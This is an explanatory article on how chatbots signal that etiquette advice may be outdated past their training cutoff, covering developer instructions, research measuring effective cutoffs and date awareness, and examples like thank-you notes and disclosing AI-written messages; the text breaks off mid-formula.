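# How language models signal that social conventions may have changed since their training cutoff

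## What a training cutoff does to advice about manners

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a plausible next fragment. During training, a developer runs an enormous body of text through the program and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The model learns grammar and history from this text, as well as manners, such as how people word a condolence or what guests bring to dinner. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and their users ask them about gifts, weddings and difficult colleagues.

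Manners keep changing after a model's training text ends. A model that gives advice about behaviour can add a temporal caveat, a statement that the advice may be out of date. The caveat may date the advice, name the custom that may have changed, or refer the reader to someone who knows current practice. Deciding which answers need a caveat is much harder than writing one, because there is rarely a record of when a custom changed.

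### Why old models keep answering

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. The developer fixes the model's weights once training ends, so later conversations do not update them with newer events.

Developers publish their models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for one of the company's strongest models, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current Claude models, from the large Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5, so in early December 2026 even these were at least five months behind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026, with a warning that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it knows a given subject well, can therefore be more than a year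 earlier than its official one. Google DeepMind does not list the affected domains, so users can't tell whether etiquette is among them.

The gap widens for as long as a model stays on sale. A model is released some months after its training text ends. Businesses that have built products on it then want it to stay the same, so OpenAI offers fixed versions to keep performance and behaviour consistent. Companies also commit to keeping a model available for a minimum period. The dates below come from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers OpenAI's model on Amazon's cloud service, and from Anthropic's specification pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

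| Model | Training cutoff | On sale from | Retires no earlier than | Months from cutoff to that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Amazon's cloud) | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2027 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2027 | 16 to 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2027 | 14 to 15 |

These are minimums, and a model can far exceed them. Around May 2026, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose training data ended in August 2023. Anyone who asked that model about office etiquette in the spring of 2026 got advice based on data from before most offices had a view on chatbots.

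Web search partly makes up for a training cutoff. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can read recent pages while it composes an answer. But this helps only when the model runs a search and somebody has written down the current answer. Somebody has nearly always done so for a software release, but often not for a change in manners.

### Who asks a chatbot about other people

The largest recent figure comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*, which reported on it on 29 November 2026. According to a summary of that report, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. That would be around 7 percent of all conversations. OpenAI has not released the numbers itself.

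Anthropic's count is lower. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left 639,000. An automatic classifier found that people asked what they themselves should do in about 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, and 12 percent of those were about relationships. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because their user populations differ and their definitions probably do too. Anthropic's definition also leaves out many questions about etiquette, because it excludes requests for information or opinions in general terms. For example, "Should I write to my aunt about the scarf?" would count, but "Do people still write thank-you notes?" would not.

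Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 4,031 American internet users in May 2026 and classed 27 percent of them as people who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes. The share was 38 percent among those aged 30 to 49 and 14 percent among those 65 and over. Newsday reported that the category included entertainment and romantic chat as well as relationship advice. A better guide to advice-seeking is the 31 percent of this group who turned to a chatbot over family issues, according to Elon University's summary of the survey, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. That is roughly 8 percent of the whole sample. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support, which overlaps with advice about manners but is not the same.

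None of these numbers covers etiquette alone, but together they strongly suggest that millions of people ask chatbots how to behave toward others. ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes users who have a chatbot interpret a message from a prospective partner and draft the reply.

### What people do and what they approve of

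These users mostly want to know about conventions, which are shared expectations about how to behave, such as rules of etiquette, that hold because people in a group expect them of one another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things that the everyday word covers. It uses "convention" only for a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. It calls a behaviour "normative" when a widespread pattern of approval and disapproval, itself conventional, encourages that behaviour or discourages its opposite. One uncle's grumbling does not make a norm unless people generally grumble about the same thing.

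Advice about manners depends on both what people do and what others expect of them. The custom of sending a thank-you note after a gift is old and probably changes slowly. But if fewer guests send notes each year while the people who give the presents still mind not getting one, "do people still do this?" and "should I do this?" have different answers. A model trained on a lot of text about the decline of the handwritten note may answer the first question when the user asked the second.

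Another question is whether to tell colleagues that AI wrote a message they received. Hardly anyone had reason to ask this before chatbots became popular at the end of 2022, and expectations are still changing. What people do and what others approve of may well differ here, with many people using AI without saying so and recipients thinking less of them if they find out.

Dating advice suggests that the etiquette of using AI to write messages is unsettled. Logan Ury, who directs relationship science at the dating app Hinge, told the Associated Press that getting feedback on a profile is a good use of AI but advised against copying and pasting messages that a chatbot wrote. The dating coach Erika Ettin endorsed only proofreading. Hinge itself offers AI-powered conversation starters, according to ABC News. Sincerity matters more in courtship than in an email about a meeting room, so the limits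 these advisers set do not carry over to offices, but offices probably also lack an agreed standard.

### Change without a date

Social conventions often change without a specific date, an announcement or an official source to confirm the change, unlike the arrival of a new prime minister, which newspapers cover and a government website confirms.

Leibo and colleagues' account helps explain why. Among strangers, no one person can change what is appropriate. A deliberate collective campaign can, and such a campaign can be dated. Otherwise the standard shifts as many people each approve or disapprove a little differently than before, and none of those small reactions is newsworthy. Some norms are also implicit, meaning that the community has no standard wording for them. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to a conversation partner. People enforce such a norm without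 always knowing why, and they are unlikely to write about it when it changes.

Explicit norms, the ones people can state as rules, such as an employer's written policy on AI, are easier to track. So the question about the colleague may have an official, current answer at one company and no answer at another.

Other gaps in a model's knowledge have nothing to do with its training cutoff. What is appropriate between friends or within a family depends on the history of the people involved (Leibo and colleagues mention friends who take turns paying for dinner). No training text covers what a particular aunt expects after a birthday, and even a cutoff of yesterday wouldn't help. A caveat about the cutoff would be misleading here because it would imply that the model lacks the answer because its information is old.

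When a widely shared convention changes after the cutoff, neither the model nor the reader gets an obvious sign of it. The last text on the custom before the cutoff is in the present tense, like most writing about manners, and doesn't show when it stopped being true. The reader sees an equally fluent answer whether the custom is current or outdated. People often catch an outdated fact because they know the newer one, but those who ask about manners usually ask because they don't know. Colleagues who are offended may never mention it. A second opinion would help, and Anthropic found that 22 percent of people seeking guidance mentioned having gone to another source, such as family, friends or professionals. The true share could be higher, since people need not mention it.

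### Three answers to one question

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks a model with an April 2026 cutoff whether they should tell a colleague that AI wrote a message. The three answers below, invented for illustration, differ in how they treat the eight months since the cutoff.

A falsely confident answer would be, "No. Using AI to draft a work message is like using a spell-checker, and nobody expects you to mention it."

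A model that presents a changing convention as settled may happen to be right, but its training data doesn't give good grounds for assuming the convention still holds.

A model giving a blanket disclaimer might say, "For routine messages you generally don't need to mention it. Please note that my knowledge has a cutoff date and this information may be out of date."

A blanket disclaimer about a model's training cutoff is the same caveat attached to every answer, whatever the question. It is true, but the reader can't tell from it what may have changed or whom to ask.

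A targeted caveat might read, "For a routine message, probably not. If the words matter because they are yours, as in an apology or a personal thank-you, it's better to say that you had help. Expectations about this were still shifting in spring 2026, when my information ends, so it's worth checking whether your workplace has a policy or asking someone on your team what people do now."

A targeted caveat appears only where a convention is likely to have changed and the change matters. It names what may have changed, so the reader gets usable advice and can quickly check the doubtful part.

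The same three treatments have different effects for the thank-you note. A flat "Yes, send one, and soon" is a good answer, because a few months are unlikely to have overturned the custom. The blanket disclaimer does some harm here, since it can lead the reader to distrust advice that is still correct. A model that targets its caveats would normally leave this one out.

The targeted caveat therefore requires more of the model than the other two do. To treat the questions differently, the model needs some estimate of how much time has passed since its cutoff and how likely each custom is to change within a given period. How far a model attempts this depends partly on its developer's rules.

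## What developers tell their models to say about outdated knowledge

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions to their models on knowledge that may be out of date. OpenAI (2025) does so in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic does so in the system prompts of its Claude apps, which are instructions placed before a conversation. Both companies wrote with facts and news in mind. OpenAI's worked example is the population of Paraguay, and Anthropic's is who currently holds office. OpenAI's list of reasons for uncertainty does not include changing customs, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that carries an English prompt, contains nothing on etiquette or social norms. Applying the rules to a thank-you note, or to a colleague who received an AI-written message, therefore means extending them by analogy.

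### OpenAI's rule of thumb

In the "Express uncertainty" section of the Model Spec (27 October 2025 version), OpenAI asks its models to communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The model should consider how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, including gaps in knowledge, ambiguous requests, questions about the future, and outdated information, which it attributes to the model's knowledge cutoff or to rapidly changing circumstances.

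OpenAI's rule handles the two running examples fairly well. A user who reads that expectations about AI-written messages were still shifting in spring 2026 may check their employer's policy before sending one, so the caveat belongs in the answer. A similar caveat about thank-you notes would either change nothing or discourage someone from writing one, so a model that follows the rule would leave it out.

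Weighing harm works less well for manners. OpenAI's range of consequences runs from "minor inconveniences or embarrassment" to large financial costs and serious physical harm. Bad etiquette advice usually causes embarrassment, so a model could reasonably conclude that etiquette hardly ever deserves a caveat. But the damage is sometimes greater. A colleague who discovers that a chatbot wrote an apology may not quite trust the sender again. OpenAI gives no example that would help a model tell this case from an awkward moment at a dinner party.

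OpenAI also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that models should use reasoning and tools to become more certain where they can.

Under OpenAI's ranking, blanket disclaimers do harm because they turn every confident right answer into a hedged one. But the ranking is consistent with different policies on when to hedge, because OpenAI orders the outcomes without saying how much better one is than another. If hedging a wrong answer does as much good as hedging a right answer does harm, a model should hedge only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the good is nine times the harm, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 90 percent sure.

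OpenAI's ranking of five outcomes also assumes that a question has a right answer. Paraguay has a definite population, even if nobody knows the exact number, but the advice "You don't need to tell your colleague" can be right on one team and wrong on another in the same week. Even a model with high confidence about what most offices do can be unable to predict which of the five outcomes its answer will produce.

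### The population of Paraguay

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for Paraguay's population. The approved answer uses a web search and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 as of 8 January 2025, with its source. The disapproved answer gives the population as "currently" 6,109,644 according to the 2022 census, and OpenAI comments that this knowledge is likely out of date. Although the disapproved answer includes a source and a year, the word "currently" presents an old figure as a present one. Advice about manners is mostly written in the present tense, so by default it also presents old information as current.

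The two figures in the example differ by 14 percent, far more than a population normally grows in two or three years, so most of the gap probably comes from a disagreement between the census and the United Nations data behind the newer estimate. Even for a plain fact, the most recent page isn't always the best one. This matters more for manners. A search for current practice on thank-you notes may turn up a columnist who called them obsolete last month, and the model would have to judge whether ordinary people agree.

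When a caveat is needed, OpenAI prefers conversational language and no percentages, unless the user or developer asks for them. If the model has no leading guess, it can answer "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". If it has a guess that may well be wrong, OpenAI suggests "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". When the source of the doubt matters, one suggestion is "If my information is up to date". That phrase would suit the question about the colleague, but it includes no date and doesn't indicate what may have changed. In another Model Spec example, about the players on a baseball team, the approved answer opens with "As of August 2023". OpenAI uses that example to illustrate guessing which team the user means, but it also shows that a date adds only a few words.

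### How binding the Model Spec is

The Model Spec classifies "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, its lowest level of authority. Users and the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override a guideline, even without mentioning it. An etiquette app could instruct the model to answer in one confident sentence, and a user who writes "just yes or no" has probably overridden the guideline too.

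OpenAI protects its rule against lying more strongly, and only an explicit instruction can override it. The rule covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model would break it by keeping quiet about a custom that it had good grounds to think had changed. But in most cases the model knows only that months have passed, so the weaker guideline applies.

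The Model Spec is also partly an aspiration. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a target for model behaviour, not a claim that the company's models already meet it perfectly. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall on compliance with the text-only parts of the Model Spec, but that score covers so many subjects that it is weak evidence about outdated advice.

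OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, removed outdated guidance for older models that do not reason through a problem before answering, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes give only that section's title. Because a training cutoff is a limit, some of the rules on outdated information may have moved there, perhaps in different words. OpenAI does not list a change to "Express uncertainty", but it mentions a few small changes without describing them.

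The clarification about premises could also matter for manners. A user who writes "since nobody sends thank-you notes any more, can I just text?" is assuming something about current practice that the model may be unable to check. If the model accepts the assumption without comment, its advice will depend on it.

### Claude's cutoff passage

Anthropic's instructions are shorter and more direct than the Model Spec, and Claude receives them at the start of each conversation in the company's apps. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 has a passage of about 140 words on the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic first gives the date past which Claude can't answer reliably, the end of May 2026. Claude then answers as a well-informed person in May 2026 would in a conversation with somebody from the present, and it can mention this when relevant. Anthropic's software fills in the current date. The rest of the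 passage covers particular situations:

- When a question concerns events or news that may have come after the cutoff, Claude often can't know either way and tells the user so.
- For current news, such as who holds an office, Claude gives the latest information it has, notes that it may be outdated and points to web search.
- If Claude isn't certain that something it recalls is true and to the point, it admits this and suggests turning on web search.
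- Claude neither confirms nor denies claims about the time after May 2026 that it can't verify without search. It mentions the cutoff only when relevant.
- Wherever newer information could supersede its knowledge, Claude says so and directs the user to web search.

Read literally, the last instruction would put a caveat on every answer about etiquette, including the one about the thank-you note, because nearly anything Claude knows about manners could be out of date. Anthropic limits the instruction to relevant cases but doesn't define relevance, and deciding which cases are relevant is the hard part.

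A separate instruction in the same prompt is that "Disclaimers and caveats are brief", with most of the response devoted to the main answer. This limits the length of a caveat but not how often it appears, so Claude could follow it and still give a blanket disclaimer by adding one short sentence about its cutoff to every reply. Anthropic has included this instruction in successive prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks the prompts, compared two of them in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) and lists the instruction among the additions to the Fable 5.1 prompt in September. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same wording as the November prompt for Opus 5.

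The cutoff passage used to be longer. It runs to about 250 words in the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, which appears in an older copy of Anthropic's prompt collection, *System Prompts*. That prompt told Claude to flag anything it was not "absolutely certain" of. By November, Anthropic had removed "absolutely", and it had also dropped "explicitly" and "clearly" from the instructions about warning the user. The April prompt already included every situation in the list above, so the rules have stayed the same but the tone has become less insistent. Anthropic trimmed other parts of the Opus 4.7 prompt as well, so it may simply have wanted a shorter text.

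The wording doesn't adjust for how much time has passed since a model's cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) shows that this older model also received the shortened passage on 9 November, with a cutoff at the end of January. In early December, Opus 4.7 is ten months past its cutoff and Opus 5 is six months past, but their instructions are identical apart from the date. The older model has to work out for itself that it should be more careful, for example about office rules on AI, which many employers could have rewritten in the extra four months.

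### Calibration and needless caveats

Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes the character and conduct it wants the model to have. In two passages relevant to temporal caveats, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an over-cautious assistant, along with refusing reasonable requests and lecturing people who didn't ask for it.

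A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Researchers can measure this on trivia questions, which have known answers. The question about the colleague has no answer key, and a key that was correct in April 2026 might be wrong by December. A developer who wanted to train good calibration about changing manners would first have to find out how manners had changed. High confidence is easier to justify for the thank-you note.

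### Where Anthropic knows a better source

In a few places, the Opus 5 prompt contains specific instructions that are more useful than a general caveat. For children's over-the-counter medicine, Claude looks up the product's label and checks it against an official copy if web search is available. Otherwise, Anthropic forbids it to give a dose from memory, and Claude refers the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. For eating disorders, Anthropic names the helpline Claude should recommend and one it should not, because that line is permanently disconnected. Old web pages that recommend the disconnected line are presumably still part of the training text.

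Anthropic also adds news from after the training cutoff to the prompt. US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, after the training data for Opus 5 ended. In a prompt notice, Anthropic gives the dates and a link, and asks Claude to search for newer information if it can, since the situation may have changed.

These instructions work because somebody at Anthropic knew that a particular thing had changed, or knew which source had the final word. Changes in manners seldom have a date, and no source has the final word on something like a thank-you note. A developer can still warn the model without an exact date. One sentence would be enough to tell Claude that expectations about AI-written messages are changing quickly and that users should ask about local policy, but the Opus 5 prompt doesn't include one.

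### The two questions under Claude's rules

The comparison with a well-informed person works better for manners than the detailed instructions do. Someone out of touch since May who was talking to a friend in December would recommend the thank-you note without mentioning the date. Asked about the colleague, the same person would probably remember that people were still arguing about it and ask what the office does now. That answer is very close to a targeted caveat. It relies on people's ordinary sense of which customs are changing, which Anthropic leaves Claude to supply itself.

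The detailed instructions are harder to apply. A slow change in what colleagues expect of each other is neither an event nor news, so the instruction about officeholders doesn't clearly cover it. The instruction about uncertainty does, but Claude might be uncertain because it doesn't know the user's office, not because of the cutoff. The only remedy Anthropic names in this passage is web search. A search could find surveys and opinion pieces about AI at work, but rarely the staff handbook and never the colleague's own feelings, so the user would do better to ask a manager or someone on the team, or, in the aunt's case, probably a cousin.

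The rule about unverified claims can go wrong. If a user says that a country held an election in October 2026, it makes sense for Claude neither to confirm nor deny it. But suppose the user writes, "Since the summer, everyone in my department labels AI-written text. Should I?" Claude can't verify this claim about the time after May either. The user is the best available witness, though, so it makes sense for Claude to accept the report and advise them to add the label.

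Much of the prompt text Claude receives is not public. Anthropic explains in the current version of its *System prompts* page that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other, unpublished versions, so outsiders can't look up whether Claude has instructions to search before it answers a question about etiquette. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from the public prompt, it described additional blocks of text, including guidelines on web search and citations, that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is not very reliable evidence, but this one agrees with what Anthropic has disclosed.

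Updates to the published prompts also don't apply to Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. A company that offers a wedding-planning assistant based on Claude has to write its own instructions about outdated advice and decide whether to tell the model today's date. Without the date, Claude can't know whether someone is asking in June or the following spring.

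## Knowing how much time has passed

To work out how old its advice is, a model has to subtract the date its knowledge ends from the date of the conversation, and it can be wrong about either date. Researchers have measured these errors using news questions, financial data, Wikipedia pages and verb tenses, but apparently not social conventions, so their results apply to thank-you notes and AI-written messages only by analogy.

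### One model, several cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" in *Dated Data* and defined it separately for each source of text. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, for example, is the date of the Wikipedia version that its knowledge matches most closely. To find that date, they collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it is low for text that resembles the model's training data. If a model predicts the March 2020 versions best, its effective cutoff for Wikipedia is March 2020.

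For three older models, the method gave exactly the month of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. For newer models, it gave an earlier date than the copy's. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in the middle of 2019.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 crawl includes many pages that nobody has updated for years. The crawl also includes old copies of Wikipedia articles from other websites. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80 percent of Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

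The other cause is the software that developers use to remove duplicate text. It missed old copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, so outdated versions of the same page piled up. It can also remove copies that developers added on purpose. The dataset behind the three older models includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. When developers trained one of these models without the extra copies, its effective cutoff moved earlier.

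Effective cutoffs for *New York Times* articles matched the stated dates, although Cheng and colleagues could test this only on models whose web data ended by 2020. A newspaper article usually appears once, so there are few older versions to outweigh it. Etiquette pages are probably more like Wikipedia pages. A page about thank-you notes can stay online for ten years while other sites copy it, and each new crawl collects the copies again. A model's effective cutoff for manners could therefore be years before its stated one, but there seems to be no published measurement of this.

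### Finding a cutoff from the outside

Cheng and colleagues could check their results only because some developers publish their training data. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article by Ai2, the institute that makes the open OLMo models, Marone said the team had also analysed closed models but couldn't verify those findings. The method also needs a model's internal probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial chatbots.

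Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, which needs only a model's answers. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025, then checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week, whose answers nobody could have predicted. A typical question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model they tested to write "I don't know" if it didn't know, and the model that drafted the questions scored the answers from 0 to 2. They then used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average score suddenly dropped. They also counted refusals, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about events that its training text does cover.

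The researchers compared the drops with the cutoff date each developer had published and the one each model gave for itself. These five models, all from 2024 or 2025, show the range of results.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None published | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
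| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Models that misstate their cutoff nearly always put it too early. Developers had published a cutoff date for 23 of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested. Seventeen of these gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date and none gave a later one.

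GPT-OSS-120B placed its cutoff two years before the measured drop, yet it declined only 32 percent of the questions about events after the drop and got most of the rest wrong. A model can therefore place its cutoff too early and still answer too confidently about later events.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 on average until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and almost zero after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained it in phases, with less data from the later period. That may be right, but the scores of twelve models from nine companies first drop in February 2023, so a shared cause is more likely, such as harder questions from that month on or a change in the web archives that all the companies use.

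Newer models also tend to know less than their official cutoffs suggest. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models only a past month and asked which way the market had moved, up to 20 times per month. A model's effective cutoff was the last month for which it showed signs of recall. Seven models had both a measurable effective cutoff and an official one. The effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five of them, the same for one, and a month later for the other. GPT-5.5, for example, had an official cutoff of December 2025 and an effective one of June 2025.

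### Why models place their cutoff too early

People keep writing about a period for years after it ends. A training set that stops in April 2026 contains years of commentary on 2020, but only the first reactions to early 2026. Because the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered, a model that estimates its cutoff from how much it knows about each period will guess too early. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* similarly warns users that a model's knowledge is thin on anything rare, recent or niche.

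van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted the years in the training text of OLMo 2, whose data runs to December 2023. In phrases of the form "In 2015", the most common year was 2008 in the main body of text and 2010 in a smaller, higher-quality set that the developers used afterwards.

Thin coverage can't explain the largest errors. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Three other models in Pęzik and colleagues' test, including one of Google's, gave the same month. The models probably repeat ChatGPT's cutoff as their own because their training data included text written by or about ChatGPT.

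A model can correct for thin coverage of the months before its training cutoff by guessing a later cutoff than its knowledge suggests. The developer can instead state the cutoff in the system prompt, as Anthropic does for Claude, though the effective cutoff for a particular subject may differ from the stated date.

### Today's date

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested which year models treat as the current year. In one test, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and looked at the next verb. A past-tense verb implies that 1960 is over. They took the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were" as the current year implied by the model's grammar. In the other test, they asked for the current year directly, in ten wordings.

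Across 13 models not yet trained to be assistants, the verb-tense year was off from the end of the training data by an average of ten months. Direct questions worked badly at this stage. The smaller OLMo 2 model, for instance, gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years between wordings. After training on examples of an assistant following instructions, it answered 2023 for every wording. That year came largely from the examples. When van Adrichem and colleagues moved every year in them forward by 200, the model answered 2223.

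Without a date in the prompt, a model behaves as if the present were roughly the end of its training data. For a chatbot this is nearly always wrong. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was released on Amazon's cloud four months after its cutoff, and its earliest retirement date is 16 months after the cutoff. If people ask it questions at a steady rate between those dates, the average question comes ten months after the cutoff, so ten months would be a much better default than zero.

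The usual remedy is to put today's date in the system prompt, which works well for the year a model states. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model on prompts that included the year, then gave it each year from 1900 to 2250. It stated the correct year 94.6 percent of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7 percent of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Among the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, the best match rate for verb tense was 53 percent.

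A chatbot only needs to move its sense of the present forward by a year or two, so testing years as remote as 1900 overstates the problem. When the prompt gave 2029 as the current year, the small OLMo 2 model's verb tense matched. But a mismatch could still affect present-tense advice about manners. A model could correctly state that it is December 2026 and still write "most offices don't expect you to mention it" when describing offices as they were last spring. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested single sentences, not advice, and none of their models was a leading commercial chatbot.

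A date in the prompt can also affect the content of an answer. Jia gave models economic figures with dates that were wrong by more than five years. All six models from 2026 tended to make gloomier forecasts that suited the false date, as if figures from a calm year had come from the 2008 financial crisis. Jia found no such effect in the three models from 2024 that allowed a clear measurement. The newer models were drawing on what they had learned about the period around the false date. A model with an April 2026 cutoff has learned nothing about December 2026, so it can use the date to work out how long the gap is but not what happened in between.

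In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. On questions about facts, a plain instruction worked 65 to 81 percent of the time. They also tested words whose meanings have shifted, and the instruction worked for about two thirds of them. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a social convention, since a word means what its speakers expect it to mean. Having the model first briefly restate its supposed cutoff raised Llama 3.3's success rate on facts from 68 to 77 percent but made almost no difference for word meanings. This may be because facts often come with dates, while changes in usage rarely do.

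### Whether models know what they know

Even with both dates right, a model needs some idea of what it knows about a subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. They turned each fact into four prompts, or 8,904 per model. In the first, the model had to pick the right value from a short list. In the second, each value appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess by a model that doesn't know. In the third, the model had to make a prediction, again choosing between already knowing the outcome and not knowing it. The fourth repeated the third, with an instruction to assume that it was answering just before the month in question.

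When scoring accuracy, Qian and colleagues excluded any number that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. Guessing would score about 27 percent.

| Model | Right answers | Facts it claimed to know | Right answers on facts it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
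| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

GPT-5 claimed to know half as many facts as it got right, while the two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70 percent of the facts and did little better than guessing. The three models that claimed to know too little did so mainly on share prices. GPT-5 picked the right closing price 59 percent of the time but claimed to know it 5 percent of the time. Some of this gap is reasonable, because recognising a price among four options is easier than recalling it. Claims and correct answers nearly matched on the Federal Reserve's decisions, which newspapers cover heavily.

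Models can also claim knowledge of periods for which their accuracy is no better than guessing. On financial facts, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge up to the first quarter of 2023. Meta's stated cutoff for it is December 2023. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the same model's knowledge extended to September 2023, two years later than on financial facts. GPT-5 did much better on the financial facts, since its knowledge and its claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, the quarter of its stated cutoff.

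Telling models to assume an earlier date changed what most of them claimed to know but hardly changed their accuracy. GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome of 39 percent of the facts when it made predictions without a date and 1 percent with one. Its accuracy went from 76 to 75 percent.

These are multiple-choice questions about American finance, and even GPT-5 is now several generations old. Still, the results suggest that a model's own doubt is a poor guide to when it should warn that advice may be outdated. A model like GPT-5, which claims to know less than it does, would add the warning to a lot of sound advice, while one like Llama 3.3 would present old advice as current.

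### How a wrong date reaches the caveat

A model's estimate of whether a custom has changed depends on its estimate of how much time has passed. In the earlier example, the model with an April 2026 cutoff gets the question about the colleague in December, so the true gap is eight months.

If the developer of a workplace app leaves today's date out of the prompt, the model behaves as if no time has passed since its training cutoff and omits any caveat that depends on elapsed time. This gives the user false confidence, which grows with every month the app stays in service.

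If the prompt includes today's date but not the cutoff, and the model places its cutoff a year too early, as Grok-4 did, it calculates a gap of 20 months. A caveat on the colleague question is still reasonable, but a gap that long may also make the model doubt its advice about thank-you notes.

If the prompt gives both the current date and the training cutoff, the model calculates a gap of eight months. But if most of its text about office manners dates from spring 2025, the real gap is 20 months. The model may then omit the caveat or describe year-old advice as current "as of spring 2026". A wrong date can be worse than no date because it gives the reader a specific reason to trust the advice.

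Developers can prevent the errors in the first two cases by stating both dates in one sentence of the system prompt. The error in the third case is harder to fix because nobody knows the effective cutoff for manners. A model could treat its knowledge of manners as somewhat older than its stated cutoff. Jia's results for market data suggest an allowance of three to eight months, and etiquette may need more because old pages about it stay online for a long time.

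## Judging which advice may have aged

Judging whether advice has aged requires considering both the time since the training cutoff and the convention's volatility, which is how likely it is to change within a given period. Eighteen months is long enough for chatbot etiquette to change, but probably not for the conventions of condolence letters.

### The simplest formula

Suppose that a custom has the same small chance of changing in every month, whatever has happened before. Let r be its yearly rate of change and t the number of years since the model's effective cutoff. The chance that the custom has changed is then

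p = 1 − exp(−rt)

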